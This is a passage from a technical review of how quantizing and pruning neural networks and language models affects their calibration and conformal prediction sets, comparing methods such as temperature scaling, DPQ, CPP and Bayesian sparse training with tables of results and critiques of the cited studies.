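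The Brier score and UBCE each improved in 19 of 24 cases. Four of the five cases where UBCE got worse involved Qwen2.5-7B's probability of "yes", for which UBCE rose by between 40% and 53%.

As with temperature scaling, much of the improvement goes beyond repairing the damage from quantization. Quantization had changed Mistral-7B's Brier scores by less than 3%, but the soft prompt lowered them by 26% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues did not train a soft prompt for the full-precision models, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to quantization.

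They also compared the method with temperature scaling and isotonic regression, on 4-bit Mistral-7B and ARC-Challenge questions. The table shows Brier scores.

| Method | GPTQ, "yes" probability | GPTQ, stated | bitsandbytes, "yes" probability | bitsandbytes, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.248 |
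| Soft prompt | 0.181 | 0.244 | 0.176 | 0.286 |

Zhong and colleagues write that their method beat both baselines on every measure, but it had the worst Brier score in the last column. The baselines were also weak. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so temperature scaling had apparently flattened nearly all the confidences to about 0.5. Isotonic regression can always assign every answer the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on its fitting data, which gives a Brier score of at most 0.25 on similar data. Its scores of 0.261 and 0.298 suggest that it was fitted on too few answers or on answers unlike those in the test.

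The soft prompt can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 64.8% to 74.6% with GPTQ, and on CommonsenseQA from 55.5% to 71.7% with bitsandbytes. It fell slightly on CommonsenseQA with GPTQ. On MMLU, a broad exam that training did not cover, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.9%. The method is therefore closer to light retraining for particular tasks than to recalibration. It takes 50 passes through thousands of labelled examples, while fitting a temperature takes one run over a held-out set.

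### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on a single trustworthy probability and builds a prediction set instead. The split version works on a frozen model with held-out labels:

1. Give each held-out input a nonconformity score, which is high when the right answer looks unlikely to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability of the right answer.
2. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate.
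3. For a new input, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and $\alpha$ = 0.1, $k$ is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, rounded up to 901, so the threshold is the 901st score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30.

The guarantee holds because, if the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 901 is therefore 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or calibration, so it is true of a pruned, quantized or distilled model as well as the original. It does require the developer to freeze the model before scoring the held-out inputs. A threshold from the original model gives no guarantee after compression, because the old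 and new scores come from different models.

The 90% is an average over possible held-out sets. With a single set of 1,000 inputs, the true rate is typically within about 1 percentage point of 90%, and with 100 inputs it is typically within about 3.

Compression can make the sets larger, as it did for the pruned RoBERTa classifier that Shihab and colleagues tested. Suppose the compressed model gives the right answer lower probabilities, and the 901st score rises from 0.70 to 0.90. The set now includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.10, instead of at least 0.30. An input with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08 had one answer in its set before and has three now. The sets still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but a set of three diagnoses helps a doctor less than a single diagnosis. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2023) note in *On the Expected Size of Conformal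 Prediction Sets* that the size of the sets is critical to their practical use. They derive estimates and bounds for it because the coverage guarantee doesn't limit it.

### Prediction sets from pruned networks

Zhao and Bellotti (2022), in *Pruning neural networks for inductive conformal prediction* ("inductive" is another name for split), measured how pruning changes the size of these sets. They used a different score, the probability of an answer divided by the highest probability among the other answers. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three answers score 2, 0.5 and 0.17. Here a high score means a good fit, so the set excludes only answers with very low scores.

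Dividing all logits by $T$ raises each of these ratios to the power $1/T$, which keeps the scores in the same order both within and across inputs. Temperature scaling therefore does not change these sets, and neither does compression that only rescales the logits. If the sets grow, compression has made the right answers harder to distinguish from wrong ones, and temperature scaling cannot correct this.

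Zhao and Bellotti trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (photographs of clothing in ten classes) and Covtype (forest types, predicted from map data). They pruned up to 90% of the network, removing whole units with small weights or using other criteria. Their own criterion removes each unit in turn, measures how the average prediction set size changes, and prunes the units that affect it least. They retrained each pruned network for one-eighth of the original training time and set $\alpha$ to 0.01.

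The error rate stayed close to 1% in every experiment, consistent with the guarantee. Without retraining, pruning generally made the sets larger, though on MNIST most methods barely changed them up to some pruning ratio. With retraining, the sets often shrank. For two of the methods, the table shows the smallest average set size across pruning ratios, with the corresponding ratio in brackets.

| Data and hidden-layer sizes | Before pruning | Small weights removed | Pruned by set size |
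|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype, 500–300 | 1.39 | 1.43 (10%) | 1.41 (40%) |
| Covtype, 1024–1024–512 | 1.41 | 1.41 (50%) | 1.38 (70%) |
| MNIST, 500–300 | 1.18 | 1.20 (80%) | 1.19 (80%) |
| MNIST, 1024–1024–512 | 1.34 | 1.28 (80%) | 1.30 (80%) |
| FashionMNIST, 500–300 | 2.13 | 2.01 (80%) | 1.99 (60%) |
| FashionMNIST, 1024–1024–512 | 2.44 | 2.04 (80%) | 1.97 (80%) |

Pruning helped the larger networks more, and on FashionMNIST it cut the average set size from 2.44 answers to 1.97. But on MNIST the small unpruned network had smaller sets than any pruned version of the large one. Developers who can choose the network's size may therefore do as well with a small unpruned network.

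These results are probably too favourable to pruning. Each entry is the best result from several pruning ratios and two versions of the method. The pruned networks also had extra training that the originals did not, a problem shared with Mitra and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers. The method that prunes by set size used the same held-out data to choose which units to remove and to set the threshold, which breaks the requirement that the model be frozen first. Zhao and Bellotti acknowledge this and note that using separate data for the two steps would restore the guarantee. Their networks are far smaller than current image classifiers or language models, for which testing the removal of every unit in turn would be too slow.

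### When deployment data differ from the held-out data

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that the held-out inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose a compressed model gives every answer a confidence of 0.88 after scaling, and 80% of the held-out inputs are easy for it and the rest are hard. If half the inputs are hard in use, the model will be less accurate but its confidence will still be 0.88, so it will be overconfident.

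| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Held-out mix | Mix in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after scaling | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.775 |
| Share of sets with the right answer | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

On the held-out set, the model's average confidence matches its accuracy, and its prediction sets meet their 90% target. In use, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 0.1, and the sets miss the right answer at almost twice the 10% rate that the target allows. More held-out data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the recalibration already fits that data correctly and the mix of data in use is different.

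Even on the held-out mix, the sets contain the right answer only 66% of the time for hard inputs, a shortfall similar to the one Yuksekgonul and colleagues found on atypical images. Shihab and colleagues therefore advise developers to check accuracy, coverage and set size for each relevant group and under realistic changes in the data. They also advise against claiming that compression preserves reliability when the held-out population doesn't match deployment. Zhao and Bellotti also recommend measuring the error rate on test data, because biased sampling or a changing population can break the assumption behind the theoretical guarantee.

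Hooker and colleagues found that pruning can lower accuracy much more on distorted photographs than on ordinary ones. Compression can therefore make it more harmful to recalibrate a network on data unlike the data it is used on. A temperature refitted on ordinary photographs would account only for the smaller loss of accuracy, unless the distortion also lowered the network's confidence by the right amount.

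If a developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can weight the held-out examples to match it and refit. In the example, counting each hard input four times as heavily as each easy one would turn the 80–20 mix into an even one. The fitted confidence would then fall to 0.775, the accuracy in use, but it would still be too low for easy inputs and too high for hard ones. This works only for kinds of input that the held-out set contains. For new kinds, the developer has to label a sample from deployment.

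## Can calibration be protected during compression?

Recalibration can't undo all the damage from compression, so some methods act earlier by changing the data used for quantization, the rule for choosing which weights to prune, or the training of a sparse network. One quantization method kept the compressed model's answers closer to the original's on one task, but it worsened ECE about as often as ordinary quantization did. One pruning method made conformal prediction sets smaller. Two training methods lowered the ECE of small image classifiers, but neither was compared with an ordinary pruned network after temperature scaling.

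### Fitting a quantizer on doubtful inputs

GPTQ rounds each layer's weights so that the layer's outputs change little on a fitting sample. Developers often take that sample from running text, such as Wikipedia articles. Such text may contain few inputs for which the model gives two answers similar probabilities, where rounding is most likely to change the answer. If 1% of a source's examples were of this kind, a random sample of 128 would have a 28% chance of including none.

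Doubt-Preserving Quantization (DPQ), a method by Yang and colleagues, picks such inputs deliberately. It gives each input $x$ a doubt score

$$b(x) = 1 - \left(p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)\right)$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the original model's two highest option probabilities. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a score of 0.98, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The score measures hesitation rather than error, so a question that the model gets wrong with 95% confidence has a low score.

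To build a sample of $s$ examples with a share $r$ of doubtful ones, a developer does the following:

1. Collect candidate questions. Yang and colleagues used 1,024, half from the training part of ARC-Challenge and half from SQuAD2, where the model has to judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question.
2. Run the original model once on every candidate and compute the doubt scores.
3. Take the $s \times r$ candidates with the highest scores, balancing answerable and unanswerable SQuAD2 questions, and append the original model's top option or options to each.
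4. Fill the rest of the sample with generic text or random questions.
5. Run GPTQ as usual.

With $s$ = 128 and $r$ = 0.75, the sample has 96 doubtful examples and 32 generic ones. The extra computation is one run of the original model over the candidates, and the quantized model runs as fast as any other GPTQ model.

### The mismatch argument

Yang and colleagues argue that the best share of doubtful inputs depends on where the model will be used. Suppose a share $\theta$ of the inputs in use are doubtful and the rest are generic. Let $R_T$ be the average loss on those inputs and $R_q$ the average loss on the source of the fitting sample, for any loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. If no input is both doubtful and generic, then

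$$|R_T - R_q| \le |\theta - r|$$

If 20% of the inputs in deployment and 75% of those in the sample are doubtful, the flip rates in deployment and on the sample can differ by up to 0.55. If the share is 20% in both, the flip rates must be equal. Deployments with different values of $\theta$ therefore need different samples.

The inequality limits only the difference between the two losses, so many flips could remain in both places even with a perfectly matched sample, and a mismatched sample could leave few. GPTQ also minimizes rounding error in each layer's outputs, which is only indirectly related to flips. Yang and colleagues call the result a design principle and don't claim that it predicts the best ratio.

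Their own measurements on SQuAD2 fit the argument poorly. Agreement with the original's answers was 0.810 with no doubtful examples, 0.811 with 25%, 0.814 with 50%, 0.850 with 75% and 0.808 with 100%. Agreement should rise gradually as the match improves, but only the 75% result stands out. They built the fitting samples with a single random seed, so part of that peak may be due to chance.

### What the doubtful sample preserved

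Ordinary 4-bit quantization worsened ECE in 58% to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and question set that Yang and colleagues tested. With GPTQ, the share was 58% for Wikipedia text, 61% for random questions and 65% for web text. The 58% figure (42 of 72) is not clearly different from the 50% expected if quantization raised and lowered ECE equally often. Quantization reduced accuracy more consistently, in 76% to 85% of combinations.

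DPQ did not reduce the number of combinations in which expected calibration error (ECE) was worse than the original's. ECE was worse in 62.5% of combinations with the 75% mixture and in 58% with the 50% mixture.

It matched the original's answers more closely. The table shows averages over the eight models on SQuAD2. The middle column is the change in the share of questions that a model judges answerable.

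| Fitting sample | Agreement with the original | Change in share judged answerable | Divergence from the original's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia) | 0.745 | 0.227 | 0.0387 |
| C4 (web text) | 0.759 | 0.203 | 0.0342 |
| Random questions | 0.827 | 0.135 | 0.0231 |
| 75% doubtful | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.0158 |

Fitting the quantizer on random questions gives 0.082 of the 0.105 improvement over WikiText. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using text that resembles the test, and choosing doubtful examples adds a smaller amount. Some of the candidates came from SQuAD2 itself, though only from its training questions.

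One model, Llama-3.2-1B, distorts these averages. Without it, the 75% mixture's agreement rises from 0.850 to 0.936, which implies an agreement of only about 0.24 for that model. In other words, its quantized copy gave the opposite answer on about three-quarters of the questions. The mixture still beats WikiText without this model, because WikiText's average over the other seven would be at most 0.851 even if its agreement on Llama-3.2-1B had been zero. However, a similar mixture of doubtful and random examples reached 0.933 on those seven, so the advantage over the closest alternatives is very small.

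On six broad multiple-choice sets, where every question has an answer, the 75% mixture did worse than milder recipes. Its agreement with the original model was 0.818, compared with 0.832 for the 50% mixture and 0.836 for random questions of the same kind as the task. NF4 had the highest agreement, at 0.864. Yang and colleagues list 11 recipes for these sets, ranked on six measures of fidelity, and the 75% mixture came last.

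Quantizing with the mixture also did not keep right and wrong answers further apart in confidence than quantizing with random questions did. On the same six sets, mean confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones by 0.135 for the original models, 0.121 after quantization with the 75% mixture, and 0.125 after quantization with random questions.

### Pruning for small prediction sets

Split conformal prediction produces sets of answers that include the right one at a chosen rate for any frozen model, but a model damaged by compression needs larger sets to reach that rate. Calibration-Preserving Pruning (CPP), by Shihab and colleagues, tries to choose which weights to remove so that the sets stay small.

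The method uses the nonconformity score $s(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$. Setting a weight $\theta_j$ to zero changes this score by roughly the weight times the score's slope with respect to it. CPP averages the square of that change over $n$ labelled examples:

$$I_{\text{cal}}(\theta_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\theta_j \, \frac{\partial s(x_i, y_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a slope of 0.1, and another is 0.2 with a slope of 3. Removing the first changes the score by about 0.05, and removing the second changes it by about 0.6. A pruner that ranks weights only by size would remove the second first, but this term favours keeping it. The squaring has to be done for each example before averaging, because if the slope is +3 on one example and −3 on another, the average slope is zero even though removing the weight would change both scores.

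CPP adds this term to the importance score $I_{\text{base}}$ of an existing pruner:

$$I_{\text{CPP}} = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{I}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tilde{I}_{\text{cal}}$$

The tildes mean that both scores are on a common scale within each weight matrix. The base pruner is either Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its inputs, or SparseGPT, which estimates how much the layer's outputs would change. The full procedure has five steps:

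1. Compute both scores on 1,024 labelled examples.
2. Prune the original model four times, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.
3. For each version, fit a provisional conformal threshold on 512 further examples, then measure accuracy, coverage and set size on another 512.
4. Discard any version that covers the right answer less than 88% of the time or is more than 2 points less accurate than the version with $\lambda$ = 0. Of the rest, keep the one with the smallest sets, or use $\lambda$ = 0 if no other version qualifies.
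5. Freeze that model and fit the final threshold on 1,024 examples that no earlier step has used.

On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, CPP took 31 minutes compared with 8 for Wanda, and 48 minutes compared with 25 for SparseGPT. CPP does not increase the resources needed to run the finished model.

### How much smaller the sets became

The main experiments pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B on text classification. The table shows results with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, averaged over five runs. Coverage was 0.901 or 0.902 in every case.

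| Data set | Possible labels | Accuracy, SparseGPT | Accuracy, with CPP | Set size, SparseGPT | Set size, with CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 0.347 | 0.366 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 0.327 | 0.351 | 36.7 | 32.1 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.292 | 0.326 | 68.9 | 61.7 |

The sets shrank by 10% to 15%, and accuracy rose slightly. With Wanda on DBpedia-14, sets shrank from 11.2 to 9.0 labels, but accuracy fell from 0.310 to 0.295. Across both base pruners, the pruned models were right on only 30% to 37% of DBpedia-14 texts. A set of 8.6 labels rules out fewer than six of the 14 categories, so the improved model would still give a user little help. By comparison, including each label at random 90% of the time would give sets of 12.6 labels.

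Stronger models give a better idea of how much CPP could help. On DBpedia-14, Llama-3-8B had an average set size of 4.5 before pruning, 8.9 after SparseGPT and 7.2 with CPP, which undid about two-fifths of the increase. Its accuracy was 0.78 before pruning, 0.61 after SparseGPT and 0.65 with CPP. For the pruned RoBERTa-base classifier, CPP reduced the average set from 2.31 labels to 1.88, undoing about half of the increase. Each result comes from three runs of one model on one task at one sparsity.

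Most of the gain doesn't depend on conformal prediction. For the correct label, $-\log p(y \mid x)$ is the ordinary classification loss, so $I_{\text{cal}}$ measures how much a weight matters for classifying the labelled examples. Shihab and colleagues compared it with SNIP, an older criterion that averages the absolute value of weight times slope rather than its square. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on DBpedia-14 at 50% sparsity.

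| Pruning score | Accuracy | Set size |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.310 | 11.2 |
| Wanda with SNIP | 0.352 | 9.2 |
| Wanda with CPP, right label only | 0.297 | 9.0 |
| Wanda with CPP, labels near the threshold | 0.319 | 8.4 |

Ordinary CPP shrank the prediction sets by 2.2 labels, while SNIP alone shrank them by 2.0 and produced a more accurate model. Shihab and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the two set sizes differ.

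The version in the last row does use the conformal threshold. If pruning changes every score by less than $\epsilon$, the threshold moves by at most $\epsilon$, so a label can newly enter a set only if its original score was within $2\epsilon$ above the threshold. With a threshold of 1.2 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, those are the labels with original probabilities between about 0.25 and 0.30. This version of CPP protects the scores of labels near the threshold, 2.7 per example on average, whether or not they are correct. It produced smaller sets than SNIP but a less accurate model, and took 8.8 times as long as Wanda. Removing half of a network's weights is a large change, so neither version guarantees small sets.

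### Withdrawn results

Shihab and colleagues withdrew some of their earlier results after checking where the numbers came from. Several pilot entries listed coverage below 1 for prediction sets that contained every possible label, which is impossible because such sets always contain the right one. They also withdrew projected figures for Banking77 and CLINC150, and replaced a plot of ECE without giving corrected values. The method is called calibration-preserving, but there are now no ECE results to test this.

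All 12 corrected coverages in the main comparison, which includes both base pruners with and without CPP, lie between 0.900 and 0.902. This range is surprisingly narrow, because coverage after fitting a threshold on 1,024 examples typically varies by about 0.009 from one set of examples to another, or by 0.004 after averaging five sets. Shihab and colleagues list per-run results among the materials they release, so other researchers could check this.

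### Calibration losses before pruning

In iterative pruning, a developer can try to improve calibration while the network is still dense. Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Calibrate and Prune* that the largest weights, which iterative pruning keeps, also contribute most to overconfidence. They expected pruning to find a better set of weights if the dense network was trained with a calibration loss.

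One study tried mixup and four modified losses, training the network and then pruning it iteratively, each time resetting the remaining weights to their values after the first epoch. A variance-weighted loss runs each image through the network several times with random units switched off, and pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes when the runs disagree. A likelihood-weighted loss uses the same repeated runs but pulls hardest on wrong answers. A class-balance loss discourages the network from giving nearly all images the same class, and a bin-balance loss pushes it to spread its answers evenly over the confidence bins.

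The likelihood-weighted loss is their own proposal. For each image $i$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log p_i(y_i) + \lambda\,\beta_i\,\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

where $U$ gives every class the same probability. The weight $\beta_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong, and one minus the confidence if it is right. At a confidence of 0.9, the pull towards equal probabilities is ten times stronger on a wrong answer than on a right one. This could weaken the loss when it is most needed, because a network that has memorized its training images gets nearly all of them right with high confidence.

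The bin-balance loss is harder to justify. A calibrated classifier that is right on 95% of images should give most answers at high confidence, so spreading its answers evenly across confidence bins would make it underconfident.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the calibrated networks produced pruned networks that were 0.3% to 0.5% more accurate. Venkatesh and colleagues report that ECE, NLL and the Brier score also improved at every level of pruning, but they plot these gains without giving numbers. Mixup and the two losses with repeated runs helped most. The gains were marginal on the easier MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images.

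They also took the sparse networks found on CIFAR-10, retrained them on 9,000 distorted images and tested them on 1,000 others with the same distortion. Accuracy was 10% to 12% higher than with ordinary iterative pruning for fog, frost and snow, but no higher for changed contrast. Because the retraining included the distortion, this experiment tests whether a sparse network can be reused for new data, not its confidence on inputs it wasn't trained for.

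Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the gains solely to a better choice of weights. Their design doesn't isolate that cause, because they reset each network to its weights after one epoch of training, and those weights would differ with the loss. They also don't make clear whether the later retraining rounds used the calibration loss. If so, mixup could have improved calibration whichever weights remained. Retraining both kinds of sparse network from the same starting weights with the ordinary loss would test whether the choice of weights explains the gains.

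Later work makes the calibration loss look less necessary. Mitra and colleagues lowered ECE by pruning individual weights without this loss, although extra training may explain the reduction. Arora and colleagues trained networks on partly shuffled labels, and their best pruned networks were already underconfident, so a loss that lowers confidence further would have worsened their calibration.

### Averaging several sparse networks

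Instead of adding a calibration loss, Sun, Xiong and Liang (2021), in *Sparse Deep Learning*, used Bayesian training, which treats each weight as uncertain. Before seeing the data, they assume that a weight $w$ comes from a mixture of two bell curves:

$$w \sim \lambda\, N(0, \sigma_1^2) + (1-\lambda)\, N(0, \sigma_0^2)$$

The first curve is wide and describes the weights worth keeping. The second is very narrow, so a weight drawn from it is almost zero and can be removed. A weight stays if it more likely came from the wide curve. For example, with $\sigma_0$ = 0.01, $\sigma_1$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 0.01, weights between about −0.043 and 0.043 are removed.

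Imposing this assumption from the start could trap training in a poor solution, so the method adds it gradually:

1. Train a large dense network in the usual way.
2. Slowly increase the influence of the mixture while continuing to train with added random noise.
3. Slowly narrow the curve around zero, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.
4. To get one network, reduce the noise, remove the weights below the cut-off and retrain the rest briefly. To get an average, keep the noise and combine the last 75 networks that training passes through.

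Sun and colleagues compared the accuracy of their networks with that of four other pruning methods on CIFAR-10, but reported ECE and NLL for only one of those methods, dynamic pruning with feedback (DPF). DPF lets removed weights return during training. The results in their table are averages over three runs.

| Network and share of weights kept | ECE, DPF | ECE, one network | ECE, average of 75 | NLL, DPF | NLL, one network | NLL, average of 75 |
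|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 20% | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.287 | 0.244 | 0.232 |
| ResNet-20, 10% | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.253 |
| ResNet-32, 10% | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.268 | 0.222 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-32, 5% | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.292 | 0.268 | 0.259 |

The averaged networks had an ECE 56% to 64% below DPF's, and the single networks had one 40% to 47% below. Both had a lower ECE than the dense networks (0.026). The dense networks had a better NLL (0.228 for ResNet-20 and 0.204 for ResNet-32) than any of the sparse ones, partly because they were more accurate. The averaged networks lost between 0.4 and 2.5 points of accuracy. With all three methods, ECE fell as more weights were removed and accuracy dropped, as it did with a small network in the sparse training experiments of Lei and colleagues.

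The theory behind averaging applies to averaged predictions, which require running all 75 networks on each input. At 10% of the weights each, 75 separately stored networks hold about 7.5 times as many weights as the dense network. The CigL method of Lei and colleagues avoids the extra runs and storage by averaging the weights into a single network. Sun and colleagues did not average 75 dense networks, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from sparsity rather than averaging.

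The paper's full title overstates its results by describing the framework as immune to miscalibration. The theory covers prediction uncertainty when a sparse network can describe the true relationship, and the training guarantee requires a fully connected network with a layer wider than the number of training examples. The best support comes from an artificial regression task with 2,000 input variables, of which only five matter. The method picked out those five in all ten data sets, and its 95% prediction intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time. The ResNets do not meet the width condition, and their ECE was low but not zero.

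### Truth, fidelity or small sets

The four methods protect different properties and differ in what they cost.

| Method | What it aims to protect | Extra work during compression | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPQ | Fidelity to the original | One run over the candidate questions | None |
| CPP | Small prediction sets | 1.9 to 4 times the pruning time, more for labels near the threshold | None |
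| Calibration losses before pruning | Calibration to the truth | Repeated runs per training image for two of the losses | None |
| Averaged Bayesian networks | Calibration to the truth | Training with a gradually added assumption | Up to 75 runs |

A change that increases a quantized model's agreement with the original can also worsen its calibration and accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tried their doubtful samples with AWQ, another 4-bit method. Compared with WikiText, the 75% mixture raised agreement with the original on SQuAD2 from 0.848 to 0.855, but ECE rose from 0.212 to 0.250 and accuracy fell from 0.647 to 0.630.

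The choice of fitting sample matters less for ECE if a developer recalibrates afterward. After Yang and colleagues fitted a temperature to each GPTQ model, average ECE on the six broad question sets differed by at most 0.008 between WikiText, random questions and the 75% mixture. For a developer who needs only calibrated confidence, fitting a good temperature therefore takes less work than choosing a sample carefully. The sample matters more to a developer who needs the model to give the same answers as before compression.

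SNIP's results suggest that most of the benefit in keeping prediction sets small comes from using labelled examples from the task. A developer could therefore try those examples with an ordinary pruning score before turning to the version of CPP that protects labels near the threshold.

The case for protecting calibration to the truth during compression is strongest when the model has to be trained anyway. Sparse training and iterative pruning already involve training, so changing the loss or averaging weights from late in training adds little work. The same is true of distillation, where lowering an overconfident teacher's confidence before training also lowered its student's. Neither Venkatesh and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report results for an ordinary pruned network with temperature scaling, the kind of baseline that CigL usually beat in sparse training.
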